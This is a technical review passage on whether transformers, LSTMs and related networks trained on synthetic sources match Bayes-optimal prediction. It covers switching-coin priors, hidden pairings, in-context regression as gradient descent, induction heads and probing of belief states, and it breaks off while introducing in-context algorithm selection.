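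- In the *aging prior*, the chance of a change is one half divided by the number of throws in the current segment. It is 1/2 after the first throw and 1/20 after the tenth. An algorithm called LIN computes the optimal forecasts, in time that grows with the square of the sequence length.

They trained a plain recurrent network, an LSTM, a version of each with an added memory stack, and a transformer, with ten random starts for each design. On 10,000 test sequences from the aging prior, every run of every design matched the optimum almost exactly. On the halving prior, the best run of each design was near-optimal, except for the plain recurrent network's, which had a slightly larger error. Some designs depended more than others on the random start. When the changes came at regular intervals, the networks learned the timing and predicted as well as an algorithm that is given the switching times.

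The researchers also drew segment lengths uniformly at random, a prior for which they had no exact algorithm. Networks trained on the resulting sequences predicted them better than LIN did. The method is attractive in practice because training needs only samples from the prior. But without an exact algorithm, the researchers could not measure how far the networks' predictions were from optimal.

The networks had learned the particular prior over switching times as well as a general ability to adapt. The researchers tested networks trained with the halving prior on segments of uniformly random length. Those that had come closest to Partition Tree Weighting on the halving prior tended to be the least robust. Performance also fell on sequences longer than the 256 throws used in training. The LSTMs generalized best to sequences of up to 4,096 throws, while in one example of 512 throws the transformer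 predicted poorly from about throw 256 onward. Part of this loss comes from a change in the prior, because the most likely switching time under the halving prior is the midpoint, which moves to throw 256 when the sequence has 512 throws.

Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, trained transformers and LSTMs on data from context-tree sources, in which the next symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. According to Feder and Urbanke, both kinds of network reached the loss of context-tree weighting, an algorithm that averages over all the possible trees. Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained networks on data from random programs. The ideal predictor for that data is Solomonoff's mixture, which averages over all computable sources and gives more weight to those with short programs. No algorithm can compute this mixture exactly, so the networks' loss can't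 be compared with an exact optimum.

### Elimination, tracking and recall

By 2025 researchers had shifted to asking which network designs can match the optimum, and on what kinds of problems. Agarwal and colleagues compared transformers, LSTMs, networks without attention or recurrence, and Mamba, a newer recurrent design whose memory updates depend on the input.

One task uses a secret code that pairs each of 20 inputs with a different output. The network sees some of the pairs and predicts the output for a new input. Because no output occurs twice, the optimal forecast gives equal probability to every output that has not yet appeared. After 12 pairs, each of the remaining eight outputs has a probability of 1/8. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes and the networks trained on only 100,000, so memorizing codes would not help.

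Another task uses hidden Markov models with five states and five symbols. Each sequence begins with a description of how the states change and which symbols they emit. The network must then track the probability of each state as the symbols arrive. Bayes's rule updates these probabilities by moving them forward according to the transition rule, then reweighting them by how likely each state is to emit the new symbol.

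Agarwal and colleagues report that the uncertainty of transformers with about 2.7 million parameters differed from that of the exact posterior by only 0.0001 to 0.001 bits. The transformers' full forecasts diverged from the optimum by an average of 0.0012 bits for new inputs in the code task and 0.00016 bits in the tracking task.

The tracking figure is hard to reconcile with the reported average total variation distance of 0.018, which is the share of probability that would have to move to make the forecasts equal. By a standard inequality, that distance implies an average divergence of at least 0.0009 bits. The forecasts match very closely either way, but the last digit of precision is uncertain.

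Networks of similar size without attention or recurrence missed the optimum by orders of magnitude more. The other designs differed most on a recall task, in which the network receives 16 pairs of symbols and must then give the partners of three of them. The transformer answered every question correctly by the 12th pass through the training data. Mamba reached 97.8 percent after 30 passes. The LSTM reached 0.5 percent, no better than guessing among 256 possible answers. The transformer has an advantage because its attention can go back to the right pair once the question arrives, whereas a recurrent network must already have stored all 16 pairs in a memory of fixed size.

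From these results, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Bayesian prediction has three components: accumulating evidence about something fixed, updating beliefs about something that changes, and retrieving earlier items by their content. They say transformers can do all three, Mamba can do the first two, and LSTMs can do only the first.

LSTMs matched the optimal algorithms in the switching-coin experiments even though the bias changed at hidden times, so the claim about LSTMs is too general. The results probably differ because the rule for changes was the same in every training sequence of the switching-coin experiments, so the network could store it in its weights. In the tracking task, each sequence has a new transition rule that the network must read from the input and then apply.

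### Sources whose parts share information

A single coin has one unknown number, but in text, what follows one word often helps to predict what follows another. In October 2026, Feder and Urbanke published experiments on sources that share this property with text and for which they could still compute the optimum.

Most of Feder and Urbanke's sources are Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Each symbol's list of next-symbol probabilities is called its *row*. If the rows have nothing in common, a predictor must learn each from scratch. Feder and Urbanke link the rows, so that evidence about one improves the forecasts from the others. A setting called *depth* controls how uneven the rows are. At depth zero, each row matches the source's basic symbol frequencies, and at greater depths it concentrates on a few symbols.

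The first experiments used two priors: the two-point prior, where a coin's bias is either 0.2 or 0.8, and the uniform prior, where every bias is equally likely. On the same test sequences, a two-layer transformer trained on the two-point prior had a total loss over 256 predictions 2.293 bits lower than one trained on the uniform prior. The difference between the exact predictors for the two priors was 2.290 bits. When each network was tested on coins drawn from the prior it was trained on, the difference between its total loss and the exact predictor's was too small to distinguish from zero.

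In the next source, each of 64 symbols stands for a pair of values from 1 to 8, and the two values follow independent chains. The table of pairs never changes, so a network can learn it in pretraining. A network that knows the table has to estimate only 112 free probabilities for each sequence, instead of 4,032.

A two-layer transformer learned to exploit this. Its gap reached 0.124 bits after 32 symbols but was at most 0.009 bits after 1,024. Four-layer transformers trained on the same number of sequences had a maximum gap of less than 0.05 bits. Feder and Urbanke also used the Bayes-optimal predictor to forecast how many symbols the two-layer network would need to reduce its regret to a given level. On the grid they tested, the network needed the forecast number in six of twelve comparisons and about a fifth more in the other six.

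In a third source, some symbols are frequent and others rare throughout the sequence. Each row is a distorted copy of these shared frequencies, and the predictor has to infer the shared frequencies. After 64 symbols, two-layer networks had gaps of up to 0.220 bits, while eight-layer networks trained on four times as many sequences had gaps below 0.007 bits.

### Discovering a hidden pairing

Feder and Urbanke then hid the pairing table and drew a new one for every sequence. Each of the sixteen symbols stood for a pair of values, one from a two-valued variable and one from an eight-valued variable. A network could no longer store the table in its weights and had to infer from each sequence which symbols belonged together. There are 259,459,200 distinct tables, and the exact predictor sums over all of them.

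The table gives the results for two training runs of each network. The last column adds up the gap over all 1,024 predictions.

| Predictor | Training sequences | Regret after 1,024 symbols (bits) | Total gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 6.4 million | 0.143 and 0.134 | 108 and 105 |
| 2 layers | 25.6 million | 0.128 and 0.120 | 100 and 99 |
| 4 layers | 25.6 million | 0.107 and 0.056 | 89 and 37 |
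| 8 layers | 25.6 million | 0.040 and 0.040 | 9.6 and 8.5 |
| Bayes-optimal | | 0.038 | 0 |

A Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairing and estimates all 16 rows separately has a regret of 0.124 bits after 1,024 symbols. The two-layer networks did about as badly, so at that length they gained almost nothing from the hidden pairing. Four times as much training barely helped them. The eight-layer networks nearly reached the optimum, and increasing their training from 12.8 to 25.6 million sequences cut the first run's gap to the optimum from 0.0057 to 0.0024 bits.

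Feder and Urbanke attribute these patterns to limited capacity in the small networks and too little training in the large ones. The eight-layer networks also had a different learning-rate schedule, so the comparison is not perfectly clean. The two four-layer runs used the same design and the same amount of training, yet one ended with more than twice the total gap of the other. The better run shows that a four-layer network can do better than the worse run did, so at least part of the worse run's gap must come from training that stopped short of the best solution, rather than from limited capacity.

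The optimal predictor does not know the table, so over the sequence it loses an average of 27.50 bits more than a predictor that is given the table. This extra loss can be at most the logarithm of the number of tables, 27.95 bits, so 1,024 symbols are nearly enough to identify the table completely. The eight-layer networks lost 8.5 to 9.6 bits more than the optimal predictor, or about a third of the 27.50 bits.

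### Three families in one training set

In their last training condition, Feder and Urbanke mixed three families of sources with 64 symbols: the fixed pairing, the shared frequencies, and a control family in which the rows have no common frequencies to infer. Each sequence came from one of the three with equal probability, and nothing in the input named the family. The optimal forecast is then an average of the three families' forecasts:

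$$Q_{\text{mix}}(b\mid x)=\sum_{f} w_f\,Q_f(b\mid x),\qquad w_f=\frac{Q_f(x)}{\sum_g Q_g(x)}$$

$Q_f(x)$ is the probability that family $f$ gives to the symbols seen so far, averaged over its unknown parameters. A family that predicted those symbols well therefore gets more weight in the next forecast. The predictor uses *model averaging*, which combines the families' forecasts by posterior weight instead of picking one.

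After four symbols, two-layer transformers had gaps of 0.020 and 0.019 bits in two training runs, and four-layer transformers had gaps of 0.005 and 0.003 bits. Agreement this early mainly shows that the networks divided their forecasts correctly among the families while the evidence was weak. Identifying one of three equally likely families takes 1.585 bits, and the first five symbols supply only 0.176 bits on average. Feder and Urbanke also computed the optimum for sequences of up to 1,024 symbols, but they used only 64 test sequences per family instead of 1,024. There is therefore less precise evidence that a network correctly adjusts the weight it gives each family as it sees more symbols.

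A Bayes-optimal predictor may never settle on one family. At any depth above zero, the shared-frequency family and the control family can both produce any set of rows that contains no zero probabilities, though with different likelihoods. Feder and Urbanke prove that even unlimited data would leave some doubt between the two, so a network that committed to one family at those depths would depart from the optimum.

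### Four tests beyond average loss

A small average gap is weak evidence of how well a network predicts on unfamiliar data. Feder and Urbanke therefore worked out how the Bayes-optimal predictor for the training prior responds in four situations and checked whether the transformers responded the same way. Two of the situations involve data from outside the training prior, and the other two involve particular predictions within it. The transformers' weights stayed fixed, and neither predictor received any signal about the test.

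| Situation | Quantity (bits) | Bayes-optimal | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled symbols | Regret after 1,024 symbols | 2.299 | 2.309 |
| Both chains replaced at symbol 256 | Regret after 1,024 symbols | 0.417 | 0.416 |
| Symbol appears for the first time | Saving over a uniform forecast | 0.799 | 0.793 |
| Symbol appears again | Gain from using the order of symbols | 0.262 | 0.263 |

**Scrambled symbols.** The first test takes the source with the fixed pairing and permutes its 64 symbols at random. A predictor trained on the old table now splits the symbol at each position $t$ into the wrong two values, $Y_t$ and $Z_t$, which no longer follow independent chains. The closest model that it can fit still treats them as independent, so however long the sequence, its regret cannot fall below

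$$R_\infty = \big[H(Y_{t+1}\mid Y_t)+H(Z_{t+1}\mid Z_t)\big]-H(Y_{t+1},Z_{t+1}\mid Y_t,Z_t)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the next values given the current ones. The formula takes the uncertainty of a forecast that predicts each value only from its own past and subtracts the uncertainty of one that uses all the dependencies. For sources of depth four, the result is 2.237 bits. After 1,024 symbols, the exact predictor was still above this limit at 2.299 bits, and the two-layer transformer was at 2.309 bits. On unscrambled sources of the same depth, the transformer's regret was 0.066 bits, but after 32 scrambled symbols it was 0.209 bits worse than the exact predictor. Four-layer networks reduced that difference to 0.062 bits.

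In the second test, one or both of the source's two chains switch to new transition probabilities after 256 symbols. The Bayes-optimal predictor for an unchanging source keeps its old counts and adapts slowly. Because it treats the chains as independent, two changes should add exactly twice as much regret as one. In the transformer, two changes added 0.350 bits after 1,024 symbols, compared with a predicted 0.345.

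The predicted 0.345 is twice the network's own measured response to one change, so any predictor that treats the chains separately and symmetrically would pass this test. The agreement in regret, 0.416 against 0.417 bits, is better evidence that the network adapts at the Bayes-optimal rate.

When the current symbol appears for the first time, a predictor has no observations of what follows it. With the shared-frequency source, it can still make a useful forecast because the other rows provide evidence about the common pattern. At depth one, after 64 symbols, an eight-layer transformer used this evidence to achieve a loss 0.793 bits lower than that of a uniform forecast, close to the optimal reduction of 0.799. Counting how often each symbol has occurred also works at low depth, but at depth eight it was 0.211 bits worse than the optimum, compared with 0.012 bits for the transformer. In the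 control family, where the other rows provide no such evidence, a transformer trained on that family correctly gave an almost uniform forecast.

**Copying.** When a symbol appears again, a predictor can raise the probability of whatever followed it before. To measure how much this helps, Feder and Urbanke trained a second transformer on the same sequences with the symbols shuffled, so that it could learn frequencies but not transitions. They compared the two transformers on ordered sequences, and also compared the exact predictor with a Bayesian predictor limited to frequencies. At depth zero, where the order carries no information, the first transformer and the exact predictor did slightly worse than their frequency-only counterparts. At depth three, after 64 symbols, using the order improved prediction by 0.262 bits for the exact predictor and 0.263 bits for the transformer.

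The clearest mismatch came from the simplest source. Feder and Urbanke took the network trained on coins of bias 0.2 or 0.8 and tested it on a coin whose bias changed from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 throws. By throw 228, the network was predicting better than the Bayes-optimal predictor for its training prior, with regret 0.17 bits lower, so it was no longer imitating that predictor. In the same test, the network trained on uniformly random biases stayed within 0.009 bits of the Bayes-optimal predictor for its own training prior.

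A probable explanation is that the two-point network's training included practically no counts like those in the test. In 228 throws, a training coin typically lands on one side about 137 more times than on the other. The changed coin lands tails about 17 more times than heads, which practically never happened in training. The uniform prior, however, produces every ratio of heads to tails. If this explanation is right, networks still match the optimum on an unfamiliar source as long as its sufficient statistics fall within the range that training covered.

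### Statistics and estimator

To explain why transformers can imitate the Bayes-optimal predictor, Feder and Urbanke split its calculation into two parts:

$$Q_B(b\mid x)=F\big(S(x)\big)_b$$

$S$ extracts the sufficient statistics from the sequence, and the estimator $F$ turns them into a probability for each next symbol $b$. Suppose there are 64 symbols and each row of the transition matrix is drawn independently, with every possible row equally likely. The relevant statistics are then the counts of how often each symbol has followed the current one. If the current symbol has occurred six times before and $b$ came next four times, the best estimate of the probability of $b$ is (4 + 1)/(6 + 64) = 0.071. A different prior over rows would change the formula but not the counts.

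Attention is well suited to the first part because it can select the earlier occurrences of the current symbol and average what came next. The feed-forward parts then have to learn the formula. On this account, a source's difficulty depends mostly on how many steps its statistics require. With shared frequencies, the network needs totals over the whole sequence as well as counts for the current symbol. With a hidden pairing, it must collect counts for each symbol, compare them to find which symbols belong together, and then make a forecast. That would explain why the hidden pairing took eight layers when two or four were enough for the fixed one. With a mixture of families, the network has to accumulate evidence for each family and use it to weight three separate forecasts.

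The split also suggests that the gap should be largest in the middle of a sequence. At the beginning, the posterior is close to the prior and the right forecast hardly varies. Late in the sequence, the data nearly determine the answer. In between, the forecast depends on how several possibilities are weighted, which is harder to approximate. For the hidden pairing, the eight-layer networks had a gap of 0.022 to 0.025 bits after 256 symbols but about 0.002 after 1,024. Several of the other sources show a similar peak.

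Feder and Urbanke measured only forecasts and losses, so their results cannot confirm this mechanism. Nor, as they acknowledge, can the results show that a network computes a posterior. A direct test would compare the networks' attention patterns and activations with the statistics that each source requires. Their experiments used only synthetic sources, with networks of up to 26 million parameters and alphabets of up to 64 symbols. For the shared-frequency source, they tested only one rate at which frequencies fall from common to rare symbols. They also trained some of the smaller networks only once.

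## Which statistical procedures do trained networks carry out?

Different procedures can lead to the same near-optimal predictions. A program can find least-squares coefficients by solving a system of equations, or it can start from a guess and improve it step by step. After enough steps, the two methods' predictions are too similar to tell apart. They differ noticeably only when the step-by-step method stops early or the data are unusual, so researchers test networks under those conditions and also inspect their weights and attention patterns.

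### Predictions that match standard estimators

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a 12-layer transformer on linear relations with 20 inputs and no noise, drawing new coefficients for every training sequence. Least squares is Bayes-optimal for this family if it picks the smallest coefficients that fit when there are fewer than 20 examples. With 20 or more examples, it makes no error. On a scale where always predicting zero scores 1, the network's squared error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

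Memorization cannot explain this accuracy, because even the best of the 32 million coefficient vectors used in training would have given an error of about 0.2 on a new relation.

The network also shared a weakness of least squares. Garg and colleagues trained it on data without noise, then tested it with noise added to the outputs. Ridge regression is the best method for noisy data, but the network mostly tracked least squares, and the errors of both rose near 20 examples. That is just enough examples to determine the coefficients, so the fit reproduces the noise. A shared mistake is better evidence of a shared procedure than a shared success is, because many good methods succeed on the same data.

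In other tests, the network differed from least squares. Least squares still makes no error when all the inputs are tripled, but the network's error after 40 examples rose from 0.0006 to 0.58. Tripling the coefficients instead raised the error only to 0.0278. The network therefore matches least squares only for inputs of roughly the size used in training.

Garg and colleagues trained separate networks for other families of relations:

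| Relation | Examples | Transformer's error | Error of a standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 3 of 20 inputs matter | 5 | 0.58 | 0.62 (Lasso) |
| Linear, 3 of 20 inputs matter | 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 (Lasso) |
| Small neural network | 100 | 0.17 | 0.17 (training such a network on the examples) |
| Decision tree with four levels | 100 | 0.12 | 0.62 (boosted trees) |

The decision trees depend only on whether each input is positive or negative. When Garg and colleagues gave the boosted trees only the signs of the inputs, their error fell to 0.31, still well above the transformer's. No standard method did as well as the transformer on the decision trees, so nobody knows which procedure it used. For the other families, similar average errors don't show whether the methods agree on individual datasets.

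Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, found that the estimator that best matches a network depends on the network's depth and the noise in the data. Bayesian reasoning predicts the dependence on noise, since noisier data requires a larger ridge penalty. The effect of depth suggests that networks work in stages and that shallow ones have to stop early.

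### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

Gradient descent is the obvious candidate for a procedure that works in stages. It starts from a guess for the coefficients and repeatedly moves them in the direction that lowers the squared error on the examples fastest. For a relation with a single coefficient $w$ and $N$ examples $(x_i,y_i)$, one step changes the coefficient by

$$\Delta w=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-w\,x_i)\,x_i$$

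where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Akyürek and colleagues built one such step, with an added shrinkage of the coefficients, out of a chain of transformer layers. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, needed only one attention layer. They used linear attention, which omits the softmax, the operation that turns scores into positive weights with a sum of one.

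In this construction, each position holds an input and an output entry, and the output entry for the new input starts at zero. The score between two positions is the product of their inputs. To update a position, the layer multiplies each example's output entry by the score between that example and the position, adds up the results, scales the sum by $\eta/N$ and subtracts it from the position's output entry. The new input's position is updated in the same way but isn't included in the sums.

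Suppose the relation $y=2x$ supplies two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the new input is 3. With a learning rate of 0.3, the first step of gradient descent from $w=0$ moves the coefficient to $0.15\times(2\times1+4\times2)=1.5$, which predicts 4.5 for the new input. In the attention layer, the scores between the new input and the two examples are 3 and 6. The sum of the example outputs weighted by these scores is $2\times3+4\times6=30$, and scaling it by 0.15 gives the same prediction of 4.5.

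| Position | Input | Output entry at start | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Second example | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| New input | 3 | 0 | −4.5 | −5.625 |

The network gets its prediction by reversing the sign of the last row. It stores the coefficient's effects on the outputs but not the coefficient itself. The other rows now contain the part of each output that the current coefficient does not explain, so a second layer with the same weights performs a second step, which raises the prediction to 5.625. More layers would bring it closer to the correct value of 6.

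The learning rate is part of the weights, so the construction works only for inputs of a certain size. If both inputs were twice as large, a step with the same rate would overshoot and double the error in the coefficient.

### Does training find this construction?

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on noiseless relations with ten inputs, giving it ten examples per task. They compared its predictions with those of one step of gradient descent, whose learning rate they had tuned on 10,000 tasks. The two agreed closely, including in how the prediction changed with the new input. When they enlarged the inputs beyond the training range, both methods became less accurate in the same way.

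The weights provided stronger evidence. After correcting for an arbitrary scale factor, the researchers averaged the trained weights with the constructed ones, and the averaged layer had the same loss as either original. The weights of a layer this simple fully describe its computation, so there is little doubt that the trained layer performs a gradient step.

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) studies a single layer of linear attention, which has few alternatives to gradient descent. The layer's prediction is a sum of products of example entries and the new input. When the inputs and coefficients have no preferred direction or sign, the only useful products are those of an example's output, its input and the new input, and these make up a gradient step. The match between the trained layer and gradient descent may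 therefore reflect the layer's limits more than a general tendency of networks to use gradient descent.

One gradient step is not close to Bayes-optimal here either. Ten noiseless examples determine ten coefficients exactly, so least squares has no error, but a single step with the best fixed learning rate removes only about half of the squared error.

Von Oswald and colleagues describe trained transformers as *mesa-optimizers*, a term from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues on optimization procedures that arise inside trained networks. They use the term narrowly, to mean that the network has an inner procedure that lowers the squared error on the examples in the current input by changing activations. This procedure starts afresh with each sequence, whereas pretraining changes the network's weights to lower the error on new inputs across many tasks. The experiments are not evidence that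 a network has goals beyond this calculation.

### Gradient descent or something faster?

Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them with a variant they call GD++. After each step, GD++ also multiplies each input by $I-\gamma XX^{T}$, where $X$ contains all the example inputs and $\gamma$ is an adjustable number. For a five-layer network, they had to tune a learning rate and a value of $\gamma$ for every layer to get an almost perfect match.

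The transformation helps when the inputs vary much more in one direction than in another. Suppose their average square is 1 along one direction and 0.01 along another. With a learning rate of 1, plain gradient descent fits the first direction in one step but removes only 1 percent of the remaining error in the second at each step. It needs about 446 steps to reduce that error to 1.1 percent of its starting value. GD++ shrinks the inputs along directions it has already fitted, which lets later layers take larger steps without overshooting. If γ matches the learning rate and the learning rate rises by a factor of 6.75 from one layer to the next, four layers are enough.

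Fu and colleagues claimed in 2024 that transformers achieve second-order convergence rates in linear regression. Second-order methods use the curvature of the error as well as its slope. A standard example is Newton's iteration for inverting a matrix, which squares the remaining error at each step. An error of 0.99 in the flat direction falls to 0.98, then 0.96, and is below 0.01 by the ninth iteration.

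Evidence of such fast convergence counts against plain gradient descent. It does not by itself favor Newton's iteration over GD++, because the number of steps either method needs can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the ratio between the curvatures in the steepest and flattest directions. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether a method that corrects for curvature should still be called gradient descent. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) takes an intermediate position. Preconditioning gives each direction its own step size, and a network can learn suitable sizes in pretraining if all its tasks have similar inputs.

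The evidence for GD++ also weakens as the networks become more realistic. In five-layer networks with separate weights for each layer, averaging the trained and constructed weights raised the loss, at least with the simple scale correction that had worked for one layer. Networks with softmax attention still resembled the construction, but less closely. The main experiments used noiseless data, and von Oswald and colleagues left noise and penalties on the coefficients to future work. They expected their account to explain only "a limited part of a complex process".

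Gradient steps can also serve as building blocks. In 2023, Bai and colleagues used them to construct networks that carry out least squares, ridge regression and the Lasso. Such constructions prove that a transformer can perform a method, but a trained transformer may use a different one. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025) questions whether plain self-attention is suitable for in-context learning in general tasks.

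Von Oswald and colleagues also trained a network with two attention layers on regression problems in which inputs and outputs occupied separate positions, as in ordinary text. Although it had two layers, the network matched only one gradient step. Just before its performance improved, the first layer became sensitive to the neighboring position. This layer probably learned to copy each output next to its input, which left only the second layer for the gradient step.

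### Counting what came next

An *induction head* also works by copying and then comparing. It consists of two attention layers that find earlier places in a sequence resembling the current one and predict what came next there. The first layer copies preceding symbols into each position. The second layer compares the latest symbols with the stored ones and averages the symbols that followed the matches.

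Edelman and colleagues (2024) and others have analyzed induction heads on Markov chains. According to *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026), those analyses covered the extreme case in which attention selects only exact matches. The predicted probability of each continuation is then its raw frequency, which is zero for anything that has not yet followed the current context. If such a continuation occurs, the log loss is infinite.

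D'Angelo and colleagues show that the same arrangement can do better. They consider chains in which the next symbol depends on the previous $k$ symbols. In the simplest version of their construction, each matching symbol raises an attention score by β, and the softmax turns the scores into exponential weights. The probability of symbol $m$ is then

$$Q(m)=\frac{e^{\kappa}/V+\sum_{j=0}^{k}e^{\beta j}\,n_j(m)}{e^{\kappa}+\sum_{j=0}^{k}e^{\beta j}\,n_j}$$

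Here $n_j$ is the number of earlier contexts that agree with the current one in exactly $j$ places, $n_j(m)$ is how many of those came before $m$, and $V$ is the number of symbols. The terms with κ come from a special token that marks the start of the sequence, and they drop out if there is no such token.

Suppose there are five symbols and $k=2$. In a sequence of 64 symbols, the current pair has occurred twice before, followed by $m$ both times. Another 20 contexts share one symbol with it, and $m$ followed four of them. The remaining 40 share none, and $m$ followed eight. Raw counting gives $m$ a probability of 1. If each matching symbol multiplies the weight by 5, the weights are 25, 5 and 1, and the forecast becomes

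$$\frac{25\times2+5\times4+1\times8}{25\times2+5\times20+1\times40}=\frac{78}{190}=0.41$$

The partial matches move the forecast toward what usually happens in similar contexts. If each matching symbol multiplied the weight by 1,000 instead, the forecast would be 0.99, almost the same as raw counting gives.

The start token can also prevent extreme forecasts. In the construction, it stands for an equal mixture of all the symbols. If attention ignores partial matches and gives the start token as much weight as five exact matches, the token acts as one imaginary observation of each of the five symbols, and the forecast is $(2+1)/(2+5)=0.43$. This is the add-one rule, which is Bayes-optimal for chains whose rows are independent and uniformly distributed. Feder and Urbanke assigned the conversion from counts to probabilities to the feed-forward parts, but here attention performs it alone.

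D'Angelo and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on such chains, including standard transformers with feed-forward layers. With a start token, the networks came close to the Bayes-optimal predictions and divided their attention between exact matches and that token. Without one, they spread their attention over partial matches and still approached the optimum. The researchers had fixed the start token's content as the neutral mixture, so training only had to find how much attention the token should receive.

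The results changed when contexts with the same latest symbol tended to have similar continuations. Partial matches are then evidence, and the trained networks used them even when a start token was available. The networks predicted better than every rule that adds a fixed number to the counts. They also gave more weight to a match on the latest symbol than to a match on the older one, which suits this kind of data. A version of the construction with only two trainable numbers, one weight for each position in the context, did as well as the fully trained networks. The exact optimum for this kind of data has no simple formula, and the researchers leave open which weights would be best.

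Classical language models also mixed contexts of different lengths, often in fixed proportions, as in Jelinek–Mercer smoothing. In an induction head, the proportions depend on the sequence. If the full context has never occurred, its term vanishes and the shorter matches determine the forecast, so no explicit switching rule is needed. The head can also use matches with gaps, which the classical method does not use.

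### Learning which earlier symbols matter

Counting requires knowing which positions are relevant. D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, study sources in which these positions vary. To generate each symbol, the source picks one of the last $m$ positions at random and applies a fixed transition table to the symbol there. The table is the same for all sequences, so a network can store it in its weights. The probabilities of picking each position differ between sequences, so the network has to infer them.

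The natural evidence is how well each position accounts for each symbol. Suppose $m=2$, and the table gives the observed symbol a probability of 0.6 after the latest symbol and 0.2 after the one before it. The latest position's share of the responsibility is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75, and the other's is 0.25. *Mirror descent* updates the estimated probabilities by multiplying them by exponentials of the evidence and rescaling, which keeps them positive with a sum of one. Starting from equal probabilities, one step gives

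$$\hat\lambda_g\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\eta\,m\sum_t r_t(g)\Big)$$

where $r_t(g)$ is the responsibility of position $g$ for symbol $t$.

D'Angelo and Flammarion prove that with $\eta=1/(m+1)$ and a uniform prior, this estimate agrees with the Bayes-optimal one to first order when there is little evidence. In the example, one observation moves the Bayes-optimal estimate for the latest position from 0.5 to 0.5833, and the mirror-descent step gives 0.5826. After 20 such observations, the Bayes-optimal estimate is 0.93, but a single step with the same $\eta$ gives 0.999. The learning rate must therefore fall as sequences get longer, and even then a single step is not optimal.

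The calculation fits into three attention layers, which compute the responsibilities, average them, and turn the averages into attention weights on the last $m$ positions. The responsibility calculation also appears in a 2025 construction of what D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion call selective induction heads. Trained three-layer transformers had about the same error as the one-step estimate, and their attention patterns resembled the construction. Like the one-step estimate, they were near-optimal on short sequences and fell behind the optimum on longer ones. Sharing this weakness is more convincing evidence that they carry out the procedure than matching the optimum would be.

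The evidence is weaker for five-layer networks. Their error was close to that of two mirror-descent steps, though it varied somewhat between training runs. D'Angelo and Flammarion present this only as a comparison of performance and do not claim that the networks carry out two steps.

Taking more steps does not always bring the estimate closer to Bayes-optimal. If mirror descent runs until it converges, it finds the probabilities that make the observed sequence most likely, and these predict worse than the Bayes-optimal average. Stopping after a few steps keeps the estimate closer to the equal probabilities it started from, much as a prior would. Similarly, gradient descent in noisy regression converges to least squares, and stopping it early has an effect like a ridge penalty. An iterative procedure can therefore approximate Bayesian prediction without representing a posterior.

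### Reading beliefs from activations

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) looked for a posterior directly in a transformer's activations, the lists of numbers it passes from layer to layer. A *belief state* is the posterior over the hidden states of a source, such as the five states in Agarwal and colleagues' tracking task. Shai and colleagues report that these probabilities can be read from the activations.

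A belief state can contain more information than the forecast of the next symbol. For example, a source might emit two fair random bits, then a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they are equal, and repeat the pattern. Before each random bit, the best forecast is a probability of one half for a 1. But the belief states differ, because the first random bit is followed by another random bit, while the second is followed by a bit that is fully determined. A transformer can look back at earlier symbols, so it does not need to keep the full belief state at each position. Finding the full belief state there would therefore be informative about how the network works.

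Researchers usually test for such information with a *probe*, a simple model trained to predict a quantity, such as a count or a belief, from the activations. A successful probe shows that the quantity can be extracted from the activations, but the network may not use it. Since Mikulik and colleagues found matching states even in some untrained networks, a probe should at least do better on a trained network than on an untrained one. A probe can also fail when the activations do contain the quantity, because they encode it in a form too complicated for the probe.

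Altering activations is a better test of whether a network uses the information a probe finds in them. Take a network trained on coins of bias 0.2 or 0.8 that has seen three heads and one tail. It should forecast heads with probability 0.765. If an experimenter changes the activations so that the probe reads two heads and two tails, the forecast should move to 0.5. A matching change is evidence that the later layers depend on the altered activations. If the forecast stays the same, the network may not use those activations, or it may hold a second copy of the counts elsewhere. An alteration can also produce activations that never occur naturally, and the network's response to them may reveal little about how it normally works.

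Even when altering a network's internal values changes its prediction as expected, the result may be consistent with several procedures. Gradient descent and Newton's iteration both lead to least-squares coefficients, so changing the final coefficients would have the same effect in either. Altering the intermediate steps distinguishes them better. In the two-point regression above, the first layer leaves 0.5 of the first example's output unexplained. If an experimenter raised this remainder to 1, a network using gradient descent would carry the change into the second layer, and its prediction would rise from 5.625 to 5.85. A network using Newton's iteration would instead keep the original examples and refine its estimate of an inverse matrix, so it would have no such remainder to alter.

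## How can one network choose among methods without being told which to use?

Every procedure in the previous section suits only some data. The right ridge penalty depends on the noise, the Lasso suits relations in which few variables matter, and yes-or-no labels require classification instead of regression. A network that handles all of these cases has to apply different methods to different inputs, although its weights stay fixed and the input doesn't specify the method. Researchers call this *in-context algorithm selection*.

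Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, used proofs and experiments to study how one network can choose among statistical methods. A mathematical construction can prove that a network able to do this exists. Showing that trained networks behave as if they choose requires testing them, and showing that they choose by a particular mechanism requires evidence from inside them.

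### Two levels of noise

In the main example of Bai and colleagues, the output depends linearly on 20 inputs, and the noise has a standard deviation of either 0.1 or 0.5. Each coefficient comes from a normal distribution with variance 1/20. For a predictor that has the noise level σ, the Bayes-optimal method is ridge regression with the penalty

$$\lambda=\frac{d\sigma^2}{N}$$

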